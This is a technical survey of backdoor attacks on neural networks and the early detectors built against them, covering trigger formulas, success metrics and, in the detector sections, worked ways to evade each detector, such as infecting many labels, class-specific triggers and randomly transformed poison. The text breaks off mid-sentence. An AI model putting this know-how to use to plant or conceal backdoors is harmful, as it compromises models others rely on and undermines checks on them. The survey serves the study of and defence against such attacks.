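# Backdoor attacks with stacked and changing triggers, and why detectors miss them

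## How a backdoor is planted and how its success is measured

A backdoor attack alters a machine-learning model so that it works normally until its input contains a particular cue, called the trigger, and then gives an output the attacker chose. For example, a backdoored model might read road signs correctly but mistake any stop sign with a yellow square stuck on it for a speed limit sign. Researchers have studied such attacks on neural networks since 2017, at first mostly in image classifiers and later also in speech recognisers and language models. The earliest attacks used one fixed pattern in one fixed place. Later attacks move the trigger, change its form or combine several triggers, which makes them harder to find with detectors that look for a fixed pattern.

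### How a classifier picks up a second task

A classifier is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. It takes an input, such as an image, and returns a probability for each possible label. The label with the highest probability is its answer. The classifier is trained on labeled examples. A loss function scores each example, and the loss is small when the classifier gives a high probability to the example's label and large when it does not. The training algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the total loss over repeated passes through the data, called epochs. Training does not check whether the labels are correct or which part of an image the classifier uses to predict them.

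Suppose an attacker takes a few hundred training images, puts a small white square in the corner of each and changes their labels to "horse". Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, split the training loss on such a dataset into a clean task and a backdoor task. Written as sums over examples, it is

total loss = Σ ℓ(f(x), y) over the clean examples + Σ ℓ(f(T(x)), t) over the poisoned examples

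where f is the network, ℓ the loss on one example, x an input, y its label, T the operation that adds the trigger, and t the target label, the one the attacker wants triggered inputs to receive. Training lowers both sums at once. The two tasks hardly compete, because clean images do not carry the square.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) compares a backdoored network to two networks side by side, an ordinary classifier and a trigger detector, with a last layer that lets the detector override the classifier. An attacker usually cannot add a second network, because the user has fixed the architecture, so poisoned training encodes the detector in the same parameters as the classifier.

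The backdoor task is also the easier one to learn. Horses differ in colour, pose and background, while the square looks the same every time and always comes with the same label. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* poisoned a tenth of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with nine different attacks and plotted the average loss on clean and poisoned examples separately. In all nine, the loss on poisoned examples fell much faster in the first few epochs, and in six it was almost zero after two. One of those six used a trigger that differs from image to image, so the network apparently needs a consistent rule rather than identical pixels. These results are averages, and some individual poisoned examples kept a high loss. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) links the speed to simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn the simplest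 predictive feature first. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, treats the trigger as a spurious correlation like those that get into datasets by accident, except that someone added it deliberately.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) derives exactly how strong a trigger must be in a very small model, a single neuron with one quadratic term that separates two classes of Gaussian data. The attacker adds a trigger of strength α to a share π of one class and relabels those examples. If the model can only fit a straight boundary, the strength required for a given success rate scales as π^(−1/2), so with a hundred times fewer poisoned examples, the trigger must be ten times stronger. If the neuron can also align its quadratic feature with the trigger, the required strength scales as π^(−1/4), and the same reduction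 in poisoned examples requires a trigger only about 3.2 times stronger. In both cases, clean accuracy changes by an amount of order π², which is negligible when π is small. The derivation assumes perfect alignment, though gradient descent reached only 0.6 to 0.95 of it in the paper's tests, and a single neuron is much simpler than a deep network. Still, in experiments on synthetic data and three image datasets, networks that learned features needed a weaker trigger at every poison fraction.

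### BadNets and blended triggers

Papers on backdoor attacks usually start from BadNets. Gu and colleagues first tested the attack on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small bright pattern in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every clean image. They put the trigger on copies of randomly chosen training images, gave the copies new labels, added them to the training set, and retrained the network. With the single pixel, they tried all 90 ways of making the network read one digit as another. Error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of triggered digits did not get the attacker's label.

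Their road-sign experiment was closer to real use. Gu and colleagues trained three backdoored networks, each with a different trigger about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. The networks classified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of triggered stop signs, respectively, as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network without a backdoor. But the bomb-trigger network's accuracy on clean speed-limit signs had fallen from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a buyer who checked each class separately would have noticed. Gu and colleagues also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, and a backdoored network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

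Retraining the network for Swedish signs, as a user might, weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, a drop of 13.3 points. The same trigger lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points in a network retrained from a clean one. After retraining, the trigger reduced the backdoored network's accuracy in general and no longer produced one chosen label.

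In the same year Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, spread the trigger thinly over the whole image. A blended trigger mixes a pattern k into a photograph x,

triggered image = α·k + (1 − α)·x

with α between 0 and 1 setting how strongly the pattern shows. They slipped 115 such photographs, blended with random noise, into a face-recognition training set of around 600,000. The trained network then gave the target identity to 97.43% of triggered faces, and its ordinary accuracy was 97.82%, against 97.83% without poison. That success rate came from a stronger blend at test time than in the poisoned photographs. At equal strength the same network reached 53.74%, and at half that strength 1.83%. One model, in other words, supports almost any headline figure, depending on how visible a trigger the attacker will accept when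 using it.

### Who can plant a backdoor

Chen and colleagues considered an attacker inside a data-collection team who adds a few files and never sees the model. Gu and colleagues described two other attackers, a company that trains networks for hire and someone who uploads a trained network for others to adapt.

| Attacker | Controls | Does not control |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Some training examples and, usually, their labels | The rest of the data, the architecture, the training run |
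| Hired trainer | The training data, the training settings and the parameters that go back to the customer | The architecture, the customer's private test data |
| Publisher of a pre-trained model | Everything about the original model | The data and retraining with which the user adapts it |

*Deep Learning Backdoors* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) also describes two odder routes, in which attackers hide a malicious loss function in shared training code or overwrite a network's parameters in the memory of a running computer. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a software collection for testing attacks against defences, groups all these routes by whether the attacker controls only the data or the training as well. This distinction matters a good deal for changing triggers, because only an attacker who controls the training can optimise the trigger and the network together.

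Published attacks do not always fit a single category. *BackdoorBench* classifies BadNets as data poisoning, while *Deep Learning Backdoors* lists it among attacks with full access. Gu and colleagues mainly poisoned the data, but in some runs they also had to change the training settings to bring the error down, which someone who only supplied data could not have done.

### Changed labels and correct labels

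In the examples so far, the attacker relabels the poisoned images, so a frog with the trigger is labeled "horse". Anyone who looks at the image can see that the label is wrong. Clean-label poisoning avoids this by altering only images that already belong to the target class and leaving their labels correct. The attacker hopes that the network will still connect the trigger with the class.

The network can often classify a clean-label poisoned image without learning the trigger, because a triggered horse is still a horse and its ordinary features already predict the label. *Deep Learning Backdoors* reports that in one early clean-label attack the attacker had to alter more than 30% of the target class, and over 40% for a good success rate. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) got around this by making the poisoned images hard to recognise by their natural features, so that the network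 has to rely on the trigger. Its loss measurements support this explanation, since poisoned images had a low loss throughout training while the same images without the trigger kept a high one. Many later clean-label attacks also optimise the trigger or the images to make the network rely on the trigger. *Checkerboard* (2026) suggests that such optimisation is not strictly necessary, since its trigger comes from a formula that requires neither the training data nor a stand-in model.

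### What the percentages count

Three measures appear in nearly every paper on the subject. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs to which the model assigns the attacker's chosen label. Poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered.

For example, an attacker might choose "horse" as the target label for a model that is tested on 1,000 images, 100 from each of ten classes. If the model labels 940 correctly without a trigger, its clean accuracy is 94%. The tester then adds the trigger to the 900 images that do not show horses. If the model labels 810 of them "horse", the attack success rate is 810/900, or 90%. If it labels 60 of the other 90 correctly and gives 30 some third label, Wu and colleagues count the 60 separately as robust accuracy, here 60/900, or 6.7%. Images of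 horses are excluded because a model with no backdoor that recognised every horse would otherwise show an attack success rate of at least 10%. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered, so 500 altered examples in a training set of 50,000 make 1%.

The chosen label need not be the same for every input. Three schemes are common:

- **All-to-one:** every triggered input gets the same target label.
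- **All-to-all:** each triggered input gets the label after its true one, so a 3 becomes a 4 and the last class wraps round to the first. The network still has to recognise what the image shows.
- **All-to-random:** triggered inputs get a randomly drawn label.

The last scheme, all-to-random, could mean drawing a random target for each image or one for each trigger. If the target were drawn for each image, there would be no rule to learn, and on ten classes a model could match the attacker's label for a new image only about one time in ten. Gu and colleagues, who relabelled signs at random, counted any wrong answer as a success. *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) reports all-to-random success rates far above a tenth, so it presumably used one random target for each trigger, although its formula suggests a draw for each image.

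Their experiments also show how much the success rate depends on the poisoning rate and the label setting. They planted ten kinds of trigger in CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over the triggers and four network architectures. Under all-to-one labels, the average success rate was 98.50% with 10% of the data poisoned and 33.25% with 0.2% poisoned. With the poisoning rate held at 1%, it was 82.93% under all-to-one, 65.67% under all-to-random and 38.43% under all-to-all. The triggers were the same throughout, so a difference in success rate between two papers may reflect their label settings rather than the strength of their attacks.

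Measured success also depends on the dataset. Gu and colleagues' road-sign task had three labels, so a trigger that merely confused the network would produce the target label in about half of its errors. Chen and colleagues' task had 1,283 identities, and they accepted a match only when the network's confidence exceeded 0.85. Poisoning rates are also hard to compare, because some attackers replace clean examples while others add to them, and because 30% of one class is only 3% of a dataset with ten equal classes. Wu and colleagues add that results often vary widely when an attack is repeated with a different random selection of poisoned images. They built *BackdoorBench* because differing set-ups had led to unfair comparisons, and rankings are meaningful only within a common set-up like theirs.

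### Two ways to leave the fixed trigger

For a trigger that covers part of an image, *Deep Learning Backdoors* gives a general formula:

triggered image = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

Here p is the pattern, m is a mask that is 1 at each pixel the trigger covers and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. A fixed trigger has the same m and p on every input.

Variation means that m or p changes from one input to the next, and a trigger that varies in this way is dynamic. Changing m moves the trigger, and changing p alters its appearance. An attacker can choose the position and pattern at random or compute them from x. A trigger is input-specific if it is computed from the input and meant to work only on that input. Other sources use these terms more loosely. *BackdoorBench*, for example, lists WaNet, which warps the image slightly, as both "sample-specific" and "static", presumably because a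 single warping rule changes different pixels in each picture.

Combination means using more than one trigger, and here the main thing to know is which of them the backdoor requires. Under any-of activation each trigger works alone. Under all-of activation the backdoor stays shut until every required trigger is present. For two triggers, A and B:

| A present | B present | Output under any-of | Output under all-of |
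|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | true label | true label |
| yes | no | target label | true label |
| no | yes | target label | true label |
| yes | yes | target label | target label |

The rules differ in the two middle rows. If an owner happens to try trigger A alone, an any-of backdoor will activate, but a model with an all-of backdoor will appear to behave normally.

An attack can both combine triggers and vary them. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) tests an attack in which each poisoned image receives one of three triggers, chosen at random, in one of three places.

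A stacked trigger is several triggers applied one after another to the same input: T₁ alters the image, T₂ alters the result, and so on. Stacking does not determine which rule the network learns. When Li, He and colleagues stacked four triggers, the full stack reached a success rate of at least 90%, and two of its parts, tested alone at the end of training, reached 52.86% and 21.37%. The network had therefore learned neither an any-of rule nor an all-of rule. Testing only the full stack, the bottom row of the table, would not have shown this.

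## 2018 to 2019: the first detectors and what each assumes about the trigger

The owner of a suspect model does not have the trigger, so they cannot measure an attack's success rate directly, and they cannot try every possible pattern in every position. In 2018 and 2019, five research groups published detectors that work without the trigger. These detectors search for side effects of a backdoor, such as an odd group among the training examples or a label that is unusually easy to reach. Each side effect appears only if the trigger behaves in a certain way, and the groups knew some of the exceptions from the start.

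### Finding poisoned examples in the training data

Two of the detectors are for a defender who has the training data but does not know which examples are poisoned. Both use the network's activations, the numbers each layer computes from an input. If an attacker adds a white square to some frog images and relabels them "horse", the network classifies real horses by their shape and the altered frogs by the square. The activations of the two groups should therefore differ, even though their labels are the same.

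Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turn this into an outlier test:

1. Train the network on the whole dataset, poison included.
2. For every example xᵢ with a given label, record the vector of activations R(xᵢ) in a late layer and subtract the average R̄ for that label.
3. Find the direction v in which these centred vectors vary most. In linear algebra this is the top singular vector.
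4. Give each example the outlier score τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)².
5. Remove the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the defender thinks an attacker could have added. Do the same for every label, then retrain from scratch.

They also prove a condition under which the scores separate the two groups. Let ε be the poisoned share of a class, σ² an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction, and μ the average of each group. The method works if

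‖μ_clean − μ_poisoned‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

With 5% of the class poisoned, the condition requires the averages to be about 11σ apart, and with 1%, about 24σ. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may succeed with less separation. The formula shows that the method depends on a large distance between the groups compared with the spread within each.

Tran and colleagues ran the test on CIFAR-10, using a single pixel, an X or an L as the trigger. In each attack, they added 250 or 500 poisoned images, all from one other class, to a class of 5,000. In the main results, cleaning and retraining brought the attack success rate to within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained without poisoned images. Weaker backdoors were harder to clean up. With 250 poisoned images, cleaning missed between 7 and 57 of them in the four attacks with success rates below 90%, and none in the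 four with rates above 97%. Perhaps a network that has only partly learned the trigger also separates the poisoned images less clearly. The same test failed on raw pixels, so the separation comes from training.

Spectral signatures filters out suspect images but does not determine whether the dataset is poisoned. A defender who allows for up to 250 poisoned images removes 375 from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total, and at least 3,500 of those are clean.

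Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, a different group from the one behind blended triggers, do try to give a verdict. They take the activations of the last hidden layer, separate them by label, compress each vector to ten numbers and split each label's examples into two clusters with k-means, a standard method that groups points by distance. K-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poison. The paper offers three ways to decide:

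- **Reclassification.** Train a second network without the suspect cluster and let it classify that cluster. The score is l/p, where l is the number of examples that get the label they came with and p the number that get the most common other label. A score below 1 means poison, because a network that has never seen the trigger will call the altered frogs frogs.
- **Relative size.** A clean class tends to split into roughly equal halves. A poisoned class splits into a large clean cluster and a small poisoned one.
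- **Silhouette score.** This standard measure is high when two clusters fit the data well. The paper suggests a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15.

For MNIST, Chen and colleagues used one trigger with all-to-all labels, which made all ten digits targets. With 10% of each class poisoned, the clusters separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clusters of raw pixels. Accuracy was 100% on American road signs with 15% or 33% of the affected class poisoned. It was also 100% on film reviews, where the trigger was an invented signature at the end. In the digit tests, accuracy stayed at 99.9% or above when the poison for one label came from three different digits, and when the target class was itself a mixture of digits.

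Reclassification was the most reliable of the three tests. Poisoned clusters scored at most 0.13 and clean ones at least 3.54. The silhouette score was much less reliable, and for warning signs it was 0.09 both with and without poison. Relative size is also doubtful when there is a lot of poison, since one clean digit class split 70 to 30, almost the same as the 71 to 29 split for warning signs with 30% poison. Clean-label poisoning should be a problem for reclassification too, since the second network may well label an altered image of a horse as a horse.

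Both methods assume latent separability, meaning that poisoned and clean examples form distinct groups in the activations. Chen and colleagues argue that an attacker who only supplies data would find this hard to prevent, because they do not control the architecture or the training settings. That argument does not cover an attacker who runs the training. Li and colleagues' survey *Deep Learning Backdoors* mentions an attack by Tan and Shokri that adds a term to the training loss to make the two groups' activations indistinguishable.

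Even an attacker who only supplies training data can sometimes make the activations of poisoned and clean images similar. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on poisoned images whose activations were close to those of the target class. The test favoured the defence, which knew in advance which class was poisoned and could flag 135 of 800 images to find 100 poisoned ones. For most pairs of classes it found none, and at best it found almost half. Defenders still use the method. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models that process program code, where attacks that poisoned 1% of the data reached a success rate of 100%.

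### Recovering a trigger from the trained model

Someone who downloads a finished model usually has no training data to inspect. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) needs only the model and a set of clean, correctly labelled images. It treats a backdoor as a shortcut. A small square is enough to make a backdoored model call every image "horse", while getting the same result from a clean model requires changing a good part of each image.

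The method therefore searches for the smallest pattern that sends all images to a given label, a procedure known as trigger inversion. It uses the mask m and pattern p from the general trigger formula, and for a suspected target label t it solves

minimise over m and p:  Σ ℓ(f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p), t) + λ·|m|

where the sum runs over the clean images x. The first term is small when the altered images get the label t. In the second, |m| is the sum of all the mask values, so this term is small when the pattern covers little of the image. The weight λ sets the balance between the two, and the program adjusts it during the search so that more than 99% of the images reach t. Mask values can be anything between 0 and 1, because gradient descent can only work with quantities that change smoothly.

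The defender runs this search once for each label and compares the resulting sizes |m|. The comparison uses the median absolute deviation, or MAD. To calculate it, take each size's distance from the median size, and then take the median of those distances. The anomaly index of a label is

anomaly index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The factor 1.4826 makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations if the sizes are normally distributed. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its index is above 2 and its pattern is smaller than the median.

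Wang and colleagues tested this method on six infected models and their clean counterparts. Four of the infected models had BadNets-style poisoning, with a white square covering about 1% of the image as the trigger. One of these was for MNIST, one for German traffic signs and two for faces. The other two infected models were face-recognition models from the earlier Trojan Attack, which uses a trigger built to excite chosen neurons. The index was above 3 for all six infected models and below 2 for all the clean ones. The method flagged the right label in every infected model, but it also wrongly flagged 23 other labels in a face model with 1,283 people and one in another model.

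For the white squares, the inverted trigger appeared in the same place as the real one and was somewhat smaller, with a size of 12 instead of 16 in the MNIST model. For the Trojan Attack models, it appeared elsewhere in the image and was less than a fifth of the original size. Trigger inversion finds a small pattern that activates the backdoor, but not necessarily the attacker's pattern. The inverted trigger can still help repair the model. Wang and colleagues put the inverted triggers on some clean images, kept the correct labels and trained each model for one more epoch. This reduced the success rate of the original triggers to 6.7% or less in all six models.

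### An outlier needs normal labels around it

The anomaly index compares the labels of one model with each other, and a small invented example shows where this can go wrong. Suppose a classifier has ten labels and the inverted triggers have these sizes:

12, 44, 46, 48, 49, 50, 51, 52, 54, 56

The median is 49.5. The distances from it are 37.5 for the first label and between 0.5 and 6.5 for the others. The median of all ten distances is 3, so the first label's index is 37.5 / (1.4826 × 3), or about 8.4, far above the threshold of 2. No other label's index exceeds 1.5.

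Now suppose the attacker has planted a separate trigger for every label, and the sizes are

10, 11, 12, 12, 13, 14, 15, 15, 16, 17

Each of these labels is as easy to reach as the infected label was before. But the median is now 13.5 and the MAD is 1.5, so the smallest pattern has an index of 3.5 / (1.4826 × 1.5), or about 1.6, and the detector flags nothing. Infecting half of the labels is enough to avoid detection. With sizes of 12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 50, 51, 52, 54 and 56, the median is 33, the MAD rises to 19, and the smallest pattern has an index of about 0.7.

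Wang and colleagues explicitly assumed that most labels would be clean, since an attacker who wanted to stay hidden would be unlikely to plant many backdoors in one model. They also tested the limits of this assumption by planting triggers with different colour patterns for different labels. Detection failed earlier than in the invented example, presumably because real sizes are more spread out.

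| Dataset | Labels | Infected labels that Neural Cleanse could still handle |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 3 (30%) |
| German traffic signs | 43 | about 8 (18.6%) |
| Faces (PubFig) | 65 | 24 (36.9%) |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 1,283 | 375 (29.2%) |

An attacker could fairly easily exceed these limits. Adding a trigger for every label did not reduce clean accuracy in the first three models. The average attack success rate fell noticeably only in the largest model, once more than 15.6% of the labels were infected. Studies from 2024 onwards have measured detection when every label is a target.

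Only the comparison failed in these tests. The inversion still recovered the correct trigger for every infected label, and those triggers were all smaller than the ones for clean labels. Wang and colleagues suggest that a cautious defender could inspect the recovered patterns directly or treat every label as infected. When they took the second approach with a traffic-sign model in which all 43 labels had triggers, the average attack success rate fell to 2.83%.

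Wang and colleagues also planted nine triggers for the *same* label in a traffic-sign model. The triggers were identical white squares, one for each corner, each edge and the centre, and any one of them activated the backdoor. One run of the detector found and removed only one trigger, but after three rounds of detection and repair, the success rate of all nine was below 5%. The nine squares resemble a single trigger that moves, so this result suggests that inversion can still find a moving trigger if there is some fixed position in which the pattern works on every image. Input-specific triggers, which attackers began to build in 2020, have no such position.

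Trigger size was the other known limit of Neural Cleanse. In the traffic-sign model, it failed to detect the trigger when the white square was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about 19% of the image. The limit was 18% for MNIST and 39% for the face model with 1,283 labels. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of labels. When a model has more classes, a larger pattern is needed to change its output to a clean label, so a real trigger can be larger and still stand out. They add that people can spot large triggers more easily, but this is less true of a faint pattern spread over the whole image than of a white square.

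### Checking inputs while the model runs

*STRIP* (strong intentional perturbation; Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) checks each input as it arrives, without changing the model. The defender needs a few clean images and the model's output probabilities, but not its parameters.

The test blends the incoming image with many randomly chosen clean images and gives each blend to the model. If the incoming image is an ordinary 8, the answers vary with whatever digit lies on top of it. If it carries a trigger for "7", the model tends to answer 7 every time, because the trigger outweighs everything else in the picture. STRIP measures the variation with Shannon entropy. For the n-th blend,

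Hₙ = −Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ

where yᵢ is the probability that the model gives to class i, and the score of the incoming image is the average over all N blends,

H = (1/N) Σ Hₙ

With ten classes, H is 0 if the model assigns a probability of 1 to one class on each blend, and about 3.32 if it assigns every class a probability of 0.1. A low score therefore suggests a trigger. To set the threshold, the defender computes H for clean images, fits a normal distribution to the scores and chooses the share of clean inputs the system may wrongly reject.

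Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images for each trigger, with 100 blends per image. On CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, STRIP missed no triggered images when it was set to reject 1% of clean ones. For a small square on MNIST it missed 1.85%, although they write in the text that the miss rate was always below 1%. On traffic signs ten blends were enough, and the check took about 6 milliseconds, compared with under 5 for classification.

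STRIP detected nearly all triggered images even when a model had multiple triggers. Gao and colleagues planted ten triggers in a CIFAR-10 model, each for a different label, and all ten had a success rate of 100%. With the threshold set to reject 0.5% of clean images, STRIP missed at most 0.1% of the triggered images for any label. When all ten triggers led to the same label, it missed none. Every label in the first model was infected, which defeats the anomaly index, but STRIP does not compare labels, so the number of infected labels does not affect it. In both tests, each triggered image carried only one trigger.

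STRIP also detected large triggers. A cartoon picture blended over the entire image at 70% transparency had an attack success rate of 99.98%, but STRIP caught every case. It missed a small trigger only 0.1% of the time, even at 90% transparency.

Gao and colleagues also tried to evade their own detector by training a model to answer at random whenever a triggered image had another image blended into it. Triggered and clean inputs then had similar entropy, but the entropy of clean inputs had risen from an average of about 1.1 to above 3.0 and no longer followed a normal distribution. A defender would see this when setting the threshold. The experiment covers only one way of manipulating the entropy, and a more careful attacker might make the change harder to notice.

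All of this assumes that the trigger still controls the model's prediction after blending. A trigger computed for one particular image probably would not, because blending changes that image.

### Stimulating one neuron at a time

The last of the five detectors, *ABS* (artificial brain stimulation; Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019), assumes that a successful backdoor must leave at least one neuron that responds to the trigger and pushes the output towards the target label. The defender needs access to the model's internals and only one clean image per label.

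In the first stage, the program runs a clean image through the model, then varies the activation of one neuron while it holds all the others in that layer at their recorded values. It notes how high the output for each label can rise. Written out, the lift that neuron n gives to label k is

lift(n, k) = min over images x of [ highest output for k while n varies − original output for k ]

and the neuron's score is its largest lift minus its second largest. The minimum is there because a trigger has to work on every image, whereas a neuron for an ordinary feature may help on some and not on others. The subtraction removes neurons for features that several classes share, since these raise more than one label.

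Some benign neurons still score well because they represent a strong feature of one class. The second stage therefore searches for an input pattern that drives the suspect neuron to the critical activation. If it finds one that sends all the clean images to one label, the program reports a backdoor. The search usually fails for a benign neuron because its activation is linked to those of many others, and no single pattern can change it freely.

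Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 models with backdoors and 144 without, covering seven architectures and six datasets. They report detection rates above 90% in most cases and 100% in many. Some of the triggers were Instagram-style photo filters, which change the pixels of each picture differently. Neural Cleanse, which searches for one pattern of pixels, hardly detected these. ABS detected them because the filter still produced a consistent response inside the network. So in 2019 one detector could already handle a simple trigger whose pixels varied with the input.

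The paper proposes a competing detector, but it is also an early outside test of Neural Cleanse. On one CIFAR-10 model, Neural Cleanse found every trigger that covered up to 4% of the image, 40% of those that covered 6%, and none that were larger. Wang and colleagues had measured a much higher limit on their own datasets. One reason for the misses was that the search sometimes found a natural feature instead of the trigger. When a yellow rectangle was the trigger for "airplane", the result depended on the search's random starting point, and four runs in ten produced something that looked like a wing.

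ABS also makes narrow assumptions, which Liu and colleagues list. It assumes that each target label has only one trigger, that the trigger works on images of any class, and that stimulating a single neuron is enough to raise the target label's output. They explicitly exclude attacks that require combinations of triggers. They say that extending ABS to stimulate groups of neurons would need little new code, but that there would be very many groups to try. ABS's assumptions therefore don't cover the multi-part triggers that attackers developed from 2020 on.

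### Triggers that work only on some classes

Three of the detectors, Neural Cleanse, STRIP and ABS, assume that the trigger works whatever the image shows. An attacker can break this assumption by making the network respond to the trigger only on, say, stop signs. To do this, the attacker adds triggered images of other classes, with their correct labels, to the training data. Li and colleagues call the result a partial backdoor, and credit Xiang and colleagues with observing that it can evade detectors that make this assumption.

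Gao and colleagues tested such a backdoor on CIFAR-10. The trigger made the model classify images from seven classes as "horse" 98.2% of the time, but it worked on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. The entropy of triggered images still looked different from that of clean ones, but the defender could not use this difference, because choosing a threshold would have required some triggered images. Gao and colleagues concluded that STRIP was not effective against these triggers and left the problem to future work.

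Wang and colleagues partly solved this by searching separately for each pair of source and target labels, instead of searching for a pattern that sends all images to label t. This worked in a single test, on an MNIST model with one affected pair. But it would be slow on a model with many labels. On their face model, which has 1,283 labels, the original search took 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours in all. The model has more than 1.6 million pairs, so if each pair took as long as a label, the search would run for about nine months on the same hardware. They suggest that a smarter search order could make this much faster, but did not test one.

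A partial backdoor is not an unusual case for the two detectors that examine training data. Tran and colleagues took the poison for each attack from a single class, and Chen and colleagues poisoned only stop signs in their road-sign test. Both detectors depend on the poisoned examples standing apart from the clean ones, and a single source class, if anything, makes the poisoned group more compact.

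In the table below, the entries on large triggers, many infected labels, partial backdoors and combinations come from tests or concessions in the detectors' own papers. The entries on input-specific triggers, and on several triggers pulling in different directions, follow from how the methods work.

| Detector | Assumption about the trigger | Change that would violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | It moves the poisoned examples of a label far from the clean ones, mainly in one direction | Poisoned images with activations close to those of the target class; several triggers for one label that pull in different directions |
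| Activation clustering | It makes the poisoned examples of a label form a cluster of their own | Poisoned images with activations close to those of the target class |
| Neural Cleanse | One small, fixed pattern works on every image, and most labels have no such pattern | A large or input-specific trigger; triggers for many labels; a trigger that works only on some classes |
| STRIP | It controls the output even when another image is blended in | A trigger that works only on some classes, or only on the image for which the attacker computed it |
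| ABS | It is the only trigger for its label, works on every image and acts through a single neuron | A combination of required triggers; a trigger that acts through a group of neurons; a trigger that works only on some classes |

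## 2020 to 2022: triggers that change place or pattern

The detectors of 2018 and 2019 rely on a trigger that looks the same every time. In 2020, researchers found that a fixed trigger is also a problem for the attacker, because it may stop working when it moves by a few pixels. Varying the trigger solves that problem, and some kinds of variation, but not all, also defeat the detectors. Some of the reported evasions have causes other than the changing trigger.

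### A fixed trigger fails when it moves

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, planted BadNets backdoors in CIFAR-10 classifiers, with a small black and grey square in the bottom right corner as the trigger. Moving the square two or three pixels on the 32-pixel-wide test images cut the attack success rate from 100% to below 50%. Darkening the grey pixels also weakened the trigger sharply, but brightening them made no difference.

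A user can exploit this without knowing anything about the trigger. Li, Zhai and colleagues changed every image before the model classified it, either by mirroring it or by shrinking it by four pixels and padding it randomly back to full size. Both changes take almost no time, whereas Neural Cleanse took roughly 8 hours on one of their networks and 22 on the other. Mirroring lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point, and shrinking lowered it by between 2.5 and 4.3 points. Changes that left the trigger in place did not help. Even random noise strong enough to cut clean accuracy from 94.1% to 36.4% left BadNets' success rate at 100%.

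The attacker can respond by applying the same changes to the poisoned images before training. The training loss then becomes

total loss = Σ ℓ(f(x), y) over the clean examples + Σ ℓ(f(τ(T(x))), t) over the poisoned examples

where T adds the trigger as before and τ is a random mirroring, shrinking and padding, different for each poisoned image. The network now sees the trigger in many places, so it has to learn a rule that ignores the exact position. The table gives the success rates on one of the two networks, in per cent.

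| Attack | Poisoned images in training | No defence | Mirrored | Shrunk and padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Unchanged | 100.0 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| BadNets | Randomly transformed | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Blended square | Unchanged | 100.0 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Blended square | Randomly transformed | 99.9 | 99.9 | 98.7 |
| Label-consistent | Unchanged | 95.6 | 95.7 | 3.7 |
| Label-consistent | Randomly transformed | 86.0 | 86.3 | 90.9 |

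Mirroring never worked against the label-consistent attack, because the attack's trigger is symmetrical. Shrinking adds a black border, which could have become a trigger of its own, so for these tests Li, Zhai and colleagues also transformed the clean training images.

The label-consistent attack lost almost ten points when its trigger varied. Li, Zhai and colleagues attributed this to its small number of poisoned images, since a network needs more examples to learn a trigger that keeps changing. The attacker must also guess how much the defender will alter the images. When the defender shrank them by more than the attacker had trained for, the success rate fell steeply.

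Photographing a trigger also changes its position and size. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) printed some triggered images and photographed them from near and far. In all the published photographs, the backdoor trained on transformed images produced the target label and the ordinary backdoor did not. They concluded that fixed triggers are far less effective outside digital images. Gu and colleagues' Post-it note had still worked as a trigger on a real stop sign, perhaps because their training photographs showed signs, and so the trigger, at many sizes and positions.

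### Random and learned squares

In *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Salem, Wen and colleagues (2020) varied the trigger's pattern as well as its place. Their triggers are small squares of pixels, stamped on the image with the mask and pattern formula from the first section. They proposed three ways to choose the squares.

In the *random backdoor*, the attacker adds a new square of random pixel values to each poisoned image, at a position drawn from a set of allowed places. Since no pattern repeats, the network can only learn to associate a square of noise in one of these places with the target label. If there are several target labels, only the square's position can indicate which one the attacker wants. Salem and colleagues therefore gave each label a separate region of the image, within which the square could move up and down.

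The *backdoor generating network*, or BaN, learns its patterns. It is a small neural network that turns a list of random numbers into a square, and the attacker trains it together with the classifier:

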